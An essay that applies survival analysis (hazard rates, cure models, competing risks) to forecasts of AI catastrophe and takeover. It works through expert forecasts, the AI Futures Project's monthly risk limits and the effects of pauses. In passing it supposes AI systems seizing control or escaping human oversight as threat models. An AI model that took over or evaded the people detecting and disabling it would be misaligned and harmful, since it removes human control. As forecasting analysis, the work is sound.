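Some versions of the hypothesis don't require the hazard to fall to zero. In *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of the hypothesis, it requires fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk followed by risk below 1% per century. If the hazard stays at about 1% per century, or 0.01% a year, the survival function in our example is exp(−0.6) = 55% a thousand years after the peril ends and exp(−1.5) = 22% after ten thousand. It keeps falling toward zero, so the never share is zero. But for the first few centuries, this version gives almost the same probabilities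 as one in which the hazard drops to zero, and a forecast that ends in 2100 could not distinguish them.

The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in an EA Forum entry by Pablo, thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilization to protect against engineered diseases, space settlements to protect against local disasters, and AI systems with good goals to block those with bad ones. He also expects advanced technology to make stable policies possible, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction that AI police enforce for billions of years.

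Thorstad complains that people have asserted the hypothesis without defending it much, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this as a fair description of most earlier work. They defend it with an economic model in which technology raises both consumption and the hazard, and a planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. A poor society gives up nothing, because extra consumption is worth a lot to it, so the hazard rises with technology. As the society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more. It then spends enough on safety that the hazard falls.

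In one example, the hazard from all human-made existential threats is about 0.1% a year today. It rises by 2% a year, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines, and the probability that catastrophe never happens is about 65%. That corresponds to a total cumulative hazard of −ln(0.65) = 0.43. The 25 years before the peak contribute only 0.001 × (exp(0.5) − 1)/0.02 = 0.03. More than nine tenths of the danger comes after the peak because the hazard eventually declines by only 0.4% a year, taking about 170 years to halve.

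The never share in this model also depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. If γ were exactly 1, the hazard would fall only in proportion to 1/t, so catastrophe would eventually be certain. If γ were below 1, the hazard would settle at a positive constant. The model also assumes that someone chooses the best policy for the whole world, which is a strong assumption for AI in 2026.

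### A hazard that fades

A forecaster who thinks that the danger is already at its highest can use a hazard that starts at a per year and shrinks at a constant proportional rate b:

h(t) = a × exp(−bt).

Adding this up from now to time t gives

H(t) = (a/b) × (1 − exp(−bt)).

As t grows, exp(−bt) goes to zero and the cumulative hazard approaches a/b. The never share is therefore

exp(−a/b).

With a = 5% a year and b = 0.1, the hazard halves about every seven years. The total hazard is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the probability that catastrophe never happens is exp(−0.5) = 61%. The probability of catastrophe is 27% by year 10, 35% by year 20 and 39% by year 50, after which it hardly changes. The formula also gives a rough check on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Their hazard peaks at about 0.165% a year and eventually fades by 0.4% a year, so the period after the peak should add about 0.165/0.4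 = 0.41 to the total hazard, close to the 0.40 that their 65% implies.

The never share depends on the ratio of a to b, and a forecaster may have a view about a but little idea of b. If b is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the never share falls from 61% to 37%. If b is 0.2, it rises to 78%. But the probability of catastrophe in the first year is 4.8% when b is 0.05 and 4.4% when b is 0.2. Two people could therefore nearly agree about the first year and still differ by 41 percentage points on the probability that the catastrophe ever happens.

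Statisticians know this curve as a special case of the promotion-time cure model, which Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, describe as the main alternative to the mixture cure model. Its survival function is

S(t) = exp(−θF(t)),

where F(t) is an ordinary probability distribution that rises from 0 to 1. The never share is exp(−θ). The idea comes from work by Yakovlev and colleagues on how cancer cells grow. Suppose that treatment leaves behind a random number of cancer cells, averaging θ and following a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare, independent events. Each cell takes some time to grow into a detectable tumour, and F(t) is the probability that a given cell has done so by time t. The number of detectable tumours by time t is then also Poisson, with an average of θF(t), and the probability of having none is exp(−θF(t)).

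Setting θ = a/b and F(t) = 1 − exp(−bt) gives the fading hazard exactly. For AI, the "cells" could be dangerous systems that developers fail to recognise, each of which would cause a catastrophe after some delay. With θ = 0.5, the expected number of such systems is 0.5, and the probability that there are none is 61%.

F differs from the conditional timing of the catastrophe because, if there are several dangerous systems, the catastrophe happens when the quickest one causes it. In our example, F reaches 50% at 6.9 years, but the median time to catastrophe, given that one ever happens, is 5.8 years. The catastrophe has a 39.3% chance of ever happening, and its probability reaches half of that, 19.7%, at 5.8 years, when the cumulative hazard is −ln(0.803) = 0.219.

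Safety measures also have different effects in the two cure models. Suppose a new technique halves the hazard at every date. In the promotion-time model, θ drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the never share rises from 61% to 78%. In a mixture cure model, halving the hazard for the cases in which a catastrophe will eventually happen only delays it, and the never share stays at 61%. The choice between the models depends on whether avoiding a catastrophe this year prevents it permanently or only postpones it.

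A hazard can also come in waves, and a lull between waves is easy to mistake for a lasting decline. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients whose hazard rose and fell like a sine wave, coming close to zero around times 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, during the first lull, the standard tests indicated a cured group, and a mixture cure model put 54–56% of patients in it. When follow-up ended between times 6 and 7, the tests again indicated a cured group, but the estimate was 25%. The true share was zero, since the waves never stop. AI could follow this pattern if each generation of models brings new dangers that developers then learn to control. A few quiet years would then be weak evidence that the danger was fading.

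### State hazard and step hazard

All of these formulas use calendar time, but AI does not become more capable at a fixed speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, a difference that matters for proposals to slow AI down. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. A large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because each extra year adds to the exposure. A step risk arises only when the world moves to a new state, and its total need not depend on how long the move takes. Toby Ord calls this "transition risk" in *The Precipice*, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

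In AI, state hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of capability. For example, a model with harmful goals might get a chance to act on them any day it is in use. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave.

If ten advances each carry a 3% chance of catastrophe, their combined risk is 1 − 0.97^10 = 26%, whether they take two years or twenty. Adding a state hazard of 1% a year raises the total to 28% over two years and 40% over twenty. Taking twenty years instead of two therefore adds twelve percentage points of risk, all from the state hazard.

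A forecast with a fixed date can hide the risk that a slowdown adds. If the ten advances take twenty years, only one of them falls within the first two years, so the probability of catastrophe in that period is about 5% instead of 28%. The slowdown makes catastrophe much less likely within two years but more likely by the time the tenth advance is complete.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both kinds into one formula. Write A for the level of AI capability and v for the speed at which it rises. Leaving safety research aside, the hazard is

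h = u(A) + k(A) × v,

where u(A) is the state hazard per month at level A and k(A) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. A small advance dA takes a time of dA/v. Multiplying the hazard by that time gives the danger of the advance, u(A)dA/v + k(A)dA, and adding up over all levels gives

H = ∫ u(A)/v dA + ∫ k(A) dA.

The speed v appears only in the first term, the state part. Halving v doubles the time spent at each level, which doubles the state part and leaves the step part unchanged. In the extreme case of a complete pause, the step hazard stops while the state hazard continues, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

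This formula does not let safety improve during a delay, though most people who want to slow AI down expect it to. Gan therefore multiplies both hazards by a factor that shrinks as safety research accumulates, so a delay can lower the total if the research is productive enough. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar assumption, and estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower AI risk by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001%. The natural disaster estimate is based on a long record, while the AI estimate is a judgement about how much people would achieve with the extra year.

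Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same change of variable, from time to technology, to argue for faster technological progress. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress reduces the time spent exposed to the hazard at each level. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. If progress stopped, the hazard would stay at its current level for ever, and catastrophe would eventually follow. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

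That argument is about state hazard. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume that each new technology carries a fixed risk, going faster leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping lowers it by avoiding future advances. In their model, all technology also speeds up together, including safety technology, whereas the usual proposal is to slow AI capabilities and let safety research continue.

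The EA Forum article calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this idea furthest by modeling the danger as a single launch, whose chance of killing everyone declines as safety work advances. A 20% risk at one moment makes the cumulative hazard jump by −ln(0.80) = 0.223 and the survival function drop by a fifth, so the hazard rate at that moment is not finite. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch and uses one to keep the model simple. If companies use a dangerous model for months before anyone notices, it is harder to argue that AI danger comes mostly from steps, because each month adds state hazard.

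### The AI Futures Project's monthly limit

The example behind the AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1% a month starts from a takeoff at full speed, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group supposes that the takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.25) = 1.386. Spread evenly over 18 months, that is 1.386/18 = 0.077, or about 7.7% a month for the whole industry.

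The group thinks the 75% could fall to about 40% if third-party assessors limited each company's risk. It says this means an average of "roughly 1% per month" for each of three companies. The cumulative hazard for 40% is −ln(0.60) = 0.511, which is 0.170 per company, or 0.95% a month over 18 months. So the group's monthly figure is right if the takeoff still lasts about 18 months.

But limiting risk would probably make the takeoff longer. The group estimates that the United States could slow down by about a year before China caught up. Over 30 months, a 40% total probability of takeover allows each of the three companies a hazard of only 0.170/30 = 0.57% a month. If each company's hazard were 1% a month for all 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.01 × 3 × 30 = 0.9 and the probability of takeover 59%. A monthly limit determines the total risk only if the duration is also specified,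 and the example specifies a duration only for development at full speed.

The group adds that the early part of the takeoff might be less dangerous than the later part, in which case the monthly maximum could be higher than the average. In one version of this, Gan puts three quarters of the 1.386 in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months or so at full speed. The industry's hazard rate then starts at 0.47% a month and ends at 120% a month. The probability of takeover is 1 − exp(−0.347) = 29% over the first 15 months. If there has been no takeover by then, the probability of one in the last three months is 1 − exp(−1.04) = 65%. Hardly any month of this takeoff has a hazard rate near the average of 7.7%. In the same scenario, Gan finds that a limit of about 1.6% a month per company would use up a year of delay.

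Gan also assumes that half of the 1.386 is state hazard and half is step hazard. If the industry took twice as long and learned nothing extra about safety, state hazard would double to 1.386 and step hazard would stay at 0.693. The total would rise to 2.079, and the probability of takeover from 75% to 87.5%. These are scenario numbers, not estimates. Gan chose the equal split for illustration and took the 75% from the AI Futures Project.

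The never share in this scenario is 25% only because Gan counts no danger after the takeoff. One possible reason he gives is that an AI better than top experts and still under human control could help make its successors safe. If even a small constant hazard remained after that, the never share would be zero.

### Expert forecasts to 2100

Experts have given forecasts for enough dates that the same calculations can be done without a scenario of this kind. In the ninth wave of LEAP, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the expert panel that also forecast AGI answered questions about a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, much the same event as in the institute's 2022 survey. Panelists gave answers for a world of rapid progress,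 in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and for a world of slow progress, in which it is only a capable assistant by then.

With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The hazard for each interval is the increase in cumulative hazard divided by the number of years. For 2030 to 2050 with rapid progress, this is (−ln(0.95) + ln(0.99))/20 = (0.0513 − 0.0101)/20 = 0.0021, or 0.21% a year. The table treats each date as the end of the year, which makes the first interval about 4.5 years long.

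| Interval | Rapid progress, hazard per year | Slow progress, hazard per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.0101/4.5 = 0.22% | 0.0008/4.5 = 0.018% | 13 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.0412/20 = 0.21% | 0.0093/20 = 0.046% | 4.5 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.0541/50 = 0.11% | 0.0102/50 = 0.020% | 5.3 |

With rapid progress, the hazard is flat until 2050 and then halves, while with slow progress it more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back, as in a time of perils. The institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but before 2030 the risk is about thirteen times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

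Each date has its own median, so the whole curve may not match any one panelist's forecast. Averaging the hazard over an interval hides any peak inside it. The first row is the least certain because it depends on how panelists read "by 2030". If they took it to mean the start of that year, the interval is 3.5 years and the rapid hazard is 0.29% a year, which would make it fall from the beginning. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree can also make a hazard fall when none of them expects it to, although medians avoid this if everyone's hazard is constant.

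The panelists' written reasons are consistent with a hazard that eventually falls. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress is dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, a problem that should ease once they have adapted. Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The panel's forecasts for smaller disasters suggest when such warnings might come. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, which leaves a 38% chance of no such event by then. The median forecasts for when it would happen, if it happens in that period, were a 25% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall probabilities of 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The hazard is therefore about 3.1% a year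 until the end of 2031, 5.1% a year from then to 2035 and 4.0% a year from 2035 to 2050.

### After 2100

The panel's catastrophe forecasts stop at 2100, but the probability of never also depends on the hazard after that. In the rapid world, the cumulative hazard by 2100 is −ln(0.90) = 0.1054, of which 0.0541 falls between 2050 and 2100. Three simple ways of extending the hazard beyond 2100 fit the published medians equally well.

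| Hazard after 2100 | Probability by 2200 | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 90% |
| Half as much in each 50 years as in the 50 before | 14% | 85% |
| Constant at 0.108% a year | 19% | 0% |

In the second row, the next fifty years add 0.0270, the fifty after that add 0.0135, and so on. These sum to 0.0541, so the total over all time is 0.1054 + 0.0541 = 0.1595 and the never share is exp(−0.1595) = 85%. In the third row, the probability of catastrophe does not pass 50% until around 2640, but it keeps rising towards 100%.

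The experts' own figures decline slightly faster than the halving in the second row. The rapid hazard falls from 0.206% a year in 2030–2050 to 0.108% in 2050–2100, and the midpoints of those periods are 35 years apart, so it halves about every 38 years. If that trend continued smoothly, the hazard in 2100 would be about 0.068% a year and would fade by 1.84% a year. The fading formula would then add 0.068/1.84 = 0.037, for a never share of 87%. But a decline between two intervals is weak evidence about the next several centuries, and the medians don't rule out a hazard that stops falling in 2100.

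Justifying one continuation of the hazard function over another requires a view about where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from advances in capability, the hazard can reach zero when AI stops becoming more capable, or people can learn to make each further advance safely enough that the remaining risks add up to a finite total. If it comes simply from having powerful AI, some hazard continues for as long as such systems exist, and the probability of never is positive only if people keep making them safer.

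## Outcomes that end the danger first

An AI catastrophe may also never happen because something else happens first. People might find a way to make advanced AI permanently safe, which would end the danger even if it had been high the day before. Or a nuclear war might destroy industrial civilization for good, leaving nobody able to build dangerous AI. These are competing outcomes because either one makes a later AI catastrophe impossible.

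Statisticians have worked on such problems since the eighteenth century, when Bernoulli studied how death rates would change if smallpox disappeared. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, build the modern theory on the cause-specific hazard, which is the hazard rate of one outcome while all outcomes are still possible. Suppose there are two outcomes, catastrophe and lasting safety, with cause-specific hazards h_c(t) and h_s(t) and cumulative hazards H_c(t) and H_s(t). The probability that neither has happened by time t is

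S(t) = exp(−H_c(t) − H_s(t)).

In the earlier sections, S(t) was the probability that no catastrophe had occurred by time t. In this section, it is the probability that neither catastrophe nor lasting safety has occurred by then, so it falls faster.

A catastrophe happens in a short stretch of time dt only if neither outcome has happened before, which has probability S(t), and if the catastrophe then happens, which has probability h_c(t)dt. Adding this up from today gives the cumulative incidence of catastrophe:

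I_c(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_c(s)S(s)ds.

The cumulative incidence of catastrophe is the probability that it has happened by time t, accounting for outcomes that may end the danger first. It levels off below 100% because lasting safety may come first, and the remainder is the probability that it does.

### Catastrophe at 5% a year, lasting safety at 10%

Suppose that catastrophe has a constant hazard of 5% a year and lasting safety a constant hazard of 10% a year. Both numbers are invented. Then S(t) = exp(−0.15t), and

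I_c(t) = ∫₀ᵗ 0.05 × exp(−0.15s)ds = (0.05/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15t)).

As t grows, this approaches 0.05/0.15, or one third. The table compares this case with one in which lasting safety is impossible and one in which the hazard of reaching lasting safety is twice as high.

| Probability of catastrophe | No lasting safety | Safety at 10% a year | Safety at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By year 1 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
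| By year 5 | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| By year 10 | 39% | 26% | 18% |
| By year 20 | 63% | 32% | 20% |
| Ever | 100% | 33% | 20% |

The three worlds have almost the same risk of catastrophe in the first year but very different risks in the long run. As with a fading hazard, the eventual probability depends on more than the current danger, in this case on how that danger compares with the hazard of lasting safety. If faster AI progress doubled both hazards, the eventual probability would still be one third, but the catastrophes would come in half the time. If lasting safety could not arrive for the first five years, the eventual probability would rise to 22% + 0.78 × 33% = 48%.

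In the models of the previous sections, a constant hazard of 5% a year makes catastrophe certain eventually. Here the never share is two thirds, although the cause-specific hazard stays constant. The results are consistent because the earlier hazard rate covers every future without a catastrophe so far, including those that have already become safe, and that rate falls in this model. At year 10, the probability that the danger is still open is exp(−1.5) = 22%, and the probability of no catastrophe so far is 74%. The hazard rate given only no catastrophe so far is therefore 5% × 0.22/0.74 = 1.5% a year. By year 20 it is 0.4%.

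The probability of no catastrophe by time t is 2/3 + 1/3 × exp(−0.15t). This is also the formula for a mixture cure model with a never share of two thirds and a hazard of 15% a year for the remaining cases. In the two-outcome model, however, the hazard of catastrophe is never more than 5% a year. The 15% is the sum of the hazards of both outcomes, so it describes how quickly one or the other occurs. A forecaster who fits a cure model to such a curve and reads 15% as the level of danger would overstate it threefold.

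The models also differ in what people can learn. In a cure model, nobody can see whether the catastrophe is still coming. In the two-outcome model, anyone who knows at year 10 that lasting safety has not arrived should still give catastrophe a probability of one third. If they know only that there has been no catastrophe, they should give it 10%, because safety may already have arrived. Using the one-third figure requires being able to tell whether lasting safety has arrived, which could be hard.

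### Fewer catastrophes, but sooner

If the catastrophe hazard stays at 5% a year and the safety hazard doubles from 10% to 20%, the eventual probability of catastrophe drops from 33% to 20%. But the catastrophes that still happen come sooner, after an average of 4 years instead of 6.7. This is because the combined hazard rises from 15% to 25% a year, which shortens the average wait for the first outcome from 1/0.15 = 6.7 years to 1/0.25 = 4 years. With constant hazards, the average wait is the same whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety.

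More safety doesn't move any catastrophe to an earlier date, even though it makes catastrophe look closer. Counting the catastrophes in 1,000 possible futures shows this.

| Safety hazard | In the first 4 years | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 150 | 183 | 333 |
| 20% a year | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The higher safety hazard prevents 24 of the 150 early catastrophes and 109 of the 183 later ones. It prevents more of the later ones because safety has had longer to arrive before them. The average date of the remaining catastrophes moves earlier because most of the prevented catastrophes are late ones.

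Conditional timing can therefore mislead when published alone. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about safety research could truthfully change "if a catastrophe happens, I expect it in about seven years" to "in about four", and a newspaper could misreport the change as growing alarm.

### Four ways to survive

Lasting safety could take several forms. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years:

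- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau").
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (a "cultural plateau").
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity ("alignment").
- Some powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them ("oversight").

Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as failing to survive if it dies out, stays close to extinction for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity would still count as surviving if AI systems held political power but people kept a good deal of freedom in their own lives. An AI takeover in Paul Christiano's sense could therefore happen in a future that Cappelen and colleagues call safe.

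They treat the four as layers of protection. Catastrophe requires every layer to fail, so its probability is the product of the chances that each one fails, given that the layers before it have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴ = 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.1⁴ = 0.01%. A person who trusts mainly in alignment might give the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which leads to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. (For someone who gives every layer between 5% and 25%, they calculate a range of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 0.75⁴ = 32%.)

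From this they argue that a probability of catastrophe below 5% is hard to justify. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance would still need a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to get down to 5%. The argument usefully challenges optimists, but multiplying several uncertain numbers magnifies small disagreements, and the four examples above range from 0.01% to 66%.

The layers have no dates, so this method gives an eventual probability but no timing. To add timing, a forecaster can give each way of becoming safe a cause-specific hazard. Suppose a ban, alignment and oversight have hazards of 3%, 4% and 3% a year. These add up to the 10% used above, and the chance that a ban comes first is 0.03/0.15 = 20%.

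A technical barrier doesn't fit this scheme well because it isn't an event. If one exists, it exists already, even if nobody finds out for decades. A mixture cure model suits it better. A forecaster who gives an insurmountable barrier a 10% chance can apply the two-outcome model to the other 90%, which gives an eventual probability of 0.90 × 33% = 30%.

### Ending the danger or suspending it

Each of the four counts as a competing outcome only if it lasts. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any of them would last for thousands of years, and their reasons differ from one outcome to the next.

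People usually cite two technical barriers, a shortage of training data and the need for new designs that can plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these may matter for the next few decades but are less relevant over millennia. They add that AI may not need to be superintelligent to threaten humanity, because millions of roughly human-level systems could do so if people put them in charge of weapons and much of the economy. A barrier would therefore have to keep AI permanently at a level too low to pose that threat.

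A ban lasts only if governments and companies keep wanting to obey it. If it allows current AI but forbids anything stronger, the line between the two is likely to be fuzzy. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer but would require people to give up much more. Cappelen and colleagues point to accidents that have held technologies back, such as the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, but none of these setbacks has lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

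Most actual proposals aim for something shorter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes limiting the scale of AI training and having inspectors track the chips. The 2025 version aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed proper safeguards. Scher and colleagues think the agreement could work technically if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI or in ways of developing it could weaken it. A ban like this has its own hazard of failing, which may rise with time.

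AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, has an even shorter pause. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a pause in frontier development from 2035 to 2040 and asks whether such an agreement could hold. Computing power keeps growing while both countries comply, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The other country then has less time to respond, and deterring cheating requires more monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both sides for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, still short of the 60 that the scenario requires.

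According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. But *A short summary of AI 2040* says a longer pause gives some country or company more opportunity to develop superintelligence in secret.

An AI system's benign goals protect people only until someone builds a system with worse goals. Cappelen and colleagues imagine very intelligent AI systems that simply leave Earth without harming anyone. AI companies would then try to build systems they could use, so the danger would return with the next generation. Alignment could end the danger if aligned systems prevented people from building dangerous ones, as Carl Shulman expects, or if they made every later generation safe too.

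Oversight has a similar problem. As long as AI systems are safe, developers have an incentive to make them more powerful, and old safety methods may not work on the stronger systems. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that every safety method has a weak point, such as a human supervisor who misses a warning or an off switch that fails, so some risk always remains. They expect the danger to fluctuate, with bad periods whenever new capabilities get ahead of safety.

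How much this matters depends on the horizon. Suppose oversight keeps the hazard at 0.1% a year. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−3) = 95% over 3,000 years, but only 1 − exp(−0.074) = 7% by 2100, which is 74 years away. Keeping the 3,000-year total below 5% would require a hazard below 0.0513/3,000, or about one in 58,000 a year. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges also apply to shorter periods, but the argument that small risks accumulate is much weaker for a forecast that ends in 2100.

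We can add lapses to the two-outcome model. Write a for the hazard of catastrophe, b for the hazard of reaching safety and r for the probability that safety, once reached, later lapses. Assume that there is no danger while it lasts and that the old hazards return if it lapses. The eventual probability of catastrophe, P, then has two parts. Catastrophe comes first with probability a/(a + b). Otherwise safety comes first, with probability b/(a + b), and the world returns to where it started with probability r. So

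P = a/(a + b) + (b/(a + b)) × r × P,

which gives

P = a/(a + b(1 − r)).

Only the part of the safety hazard that leads to permanent safety, b(1 − r), affects the eventual probability.

| Chance that safety lapses | Eventual probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% |

A pause can still be worthwhile even if it is certain to end. Suppose a five-year pause starts today and removes all danger while it lasts. If nothing else changes, the probability of catastrophe within ten years drops from 26% to 18%, but the eventual probability stays at 33%. If researchers can also reach lasting safety during the pause, at the same 10% a year, they have a 39% chance of doing so before it ends, and the eventual probability drops to 0.61 × 33% = 20%.

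Assuming no danger during the pause is optimistic, because state hazard continues while existing systems remain in use. If half of the 5% is state hazard that continues, there is a 9% chance that catastrophe comes first during the pause and a 54% chance that neither outcome arrives before it ends. The eventual probability of catastrophe is then 9% + 0.54 × 33% = 27%, so the pause still helps, but only about half as much as it would with no danger.

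### Other disasters

A war, pandemic or other catastrophe could come before an AI catastrophe, so a forecaster may be estimating either of two probabilities, which statisticians call crude and net. The crude probability is the chance of an AI catastrophe in the real world, where another disaster might come first. The net probability is what that chance would be if no other disaster could intervene. Rodríguez (2001), in *Competing Risks*, prefers to call the net probability "cause-deleted", because the calculation removes all the other causes. The cumulative incidence gives the crude probability. If the causes are independent, the net probability is 1 − exp(−H_c(t)), which uses only the hazard of AI catastrophe.

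Confusing the two can give impossible results. Putter and colleagues analysed 329 men with HIV, recording whether an AIDS diagnosis or a switch to a more dangerous form of the virus came first. When they treated each man who had the other event first as if he had left the study, the estimated probabilities after 13 years were 56.7% for AIDS and 49.6% for the switch. These add up to 106%, although only one event can come first. The cumulative incidences were 40.8% and 37.5%, leaving a 22% probability that neither event had happened.

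For AI catastrophe, the difference is small at the probabilities experts give. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with rapid progress, was 10%. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe of that size from any cause, and the median was 15%. It calculated AI's share of that risk for each panelist, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

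To estimate the net probability, we treat the 15% as the chance of a first catastrophe and assume that AI accounts for two thirds of the hazard at every date. The total cumulative hazard is −ln(0.85) = 0.1625, and AI's part is 0.1083. Assuming the causes are independent, the probability of an AI catastrophe if no other disaster could happen first is 1 − exp(−0.1083) = 10.3%, which is 0.3 percentage points above the real-world figure. The last two rows of the table multiply all the hazards by 3 and by 10. These are our calculations, not the panel's forecasts.

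| Hazards | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI catastrophe, real world | AI catastrophe, no other disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in LEAP | 15% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| Three times as high | 39% | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| Ten times as high | 80% | 53.5% | 66.2% |

The gap in the first row is probably even smaller in reality, because a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people who could still build AI. Only a disaster that permanently stopped AI development would be a competing outcome.

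The gap can also be large when the event of interest is rare, as long as the competing one is common. Encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis is a rare complication in dialysis patients, many of whom die of something else first. *Estimating risk of encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis* attributes the widespread belief that the risk rises exponentially with time on dialysis to a failure to account for those deaths. Similarly, if a forecaster thinks that AI catastrophe is unlikely but that lasting safety will probably arrive soon, ignoring safety would greatly inflate the estimated long-run probability of catastrophe.

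Some surveys ask explicitly for a net probability. In its main question about dates, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI told researchers to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A real-world forecast also has to include the chance of disruption. If a disruption that permanently stopped AI research had an independent 5% chance of happening by 2047, the real-world figure would be between 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%, if the disruption always came at the start of the period, and 50%, if it always came at the end. This correction is small, but it would grow if disruption were more likely. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether a ban on AI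 research counts as a major negative disruption.

A forecaster also has to decide which disasters count as AI catastrophes. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, the deaths could count as an AI catastrophe or as a pandemic. Cappelen and colleagues allow either classification. Some LEAP panelists thought that AI is becoming so entangled with every kind of catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one that doesn't involve AI, while others treated non-AI dangers as substantial. The choice of classification moves probability between categories without changing what the forecaster expects to happen.

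### What removing one risk would change

If AI accounts for two thirds of a 15% risk of catastrophe and the causes are independent, removing the danger from AI would lower the total risk to 5.3%, based on a cumulative hazard of 0.0542 from the other causes. The result is slightly above 5%, a third of the original risk, because a few of the futures that escape an AI catastrophe have one from another cause.

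But the causes may well be related. Suppose all the danger lies in the 20% of futures in which governments are reckless. By 2100, an AI catastrophe comes first in half of those futures, a catastrophe from another cause comes first in a quarter, and no catastrophe happens in the remaining quarter. Overall, this gives 10% for AI and 5% for other causes, as in LEAP. The total cumulative hazard in the reckless futures is −ln(0.25) = 1.386, and other causes account for a third of it, or 0.462. Without the danger from AI, a reckless future would have a 1 − exp(−0.462) = 37% chance of a catastrophe from another cause, and the overall probability would be 0.20 × 37% = 7.4%. Removing AI, which accounts for two-thirds of the original 15%, therefore cuts the total by about half.

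The published figures alone are consistent with any value between 5% and 15%. One end of the range assumes that no future that avoids an AI catastrophe has a different kind of catastrophe instead, and the other end assumes that all such futures do.

More data on outcomes would not settle the matter. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a hypothetical date of death for each cause, which is when it would die if that cause were the only one. An observer sees only the earliest date and which cause it belongs to. Tsiatis proved that, however strongly the causes are related, some model with independent causes predicts exactly the same observations, so no amount of data on dates and causes of death can show whether the causes are independent.

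In one of Tsiatis's examples, two causes have net hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time, and the probability that the first date is later than t₁ and the second later than t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

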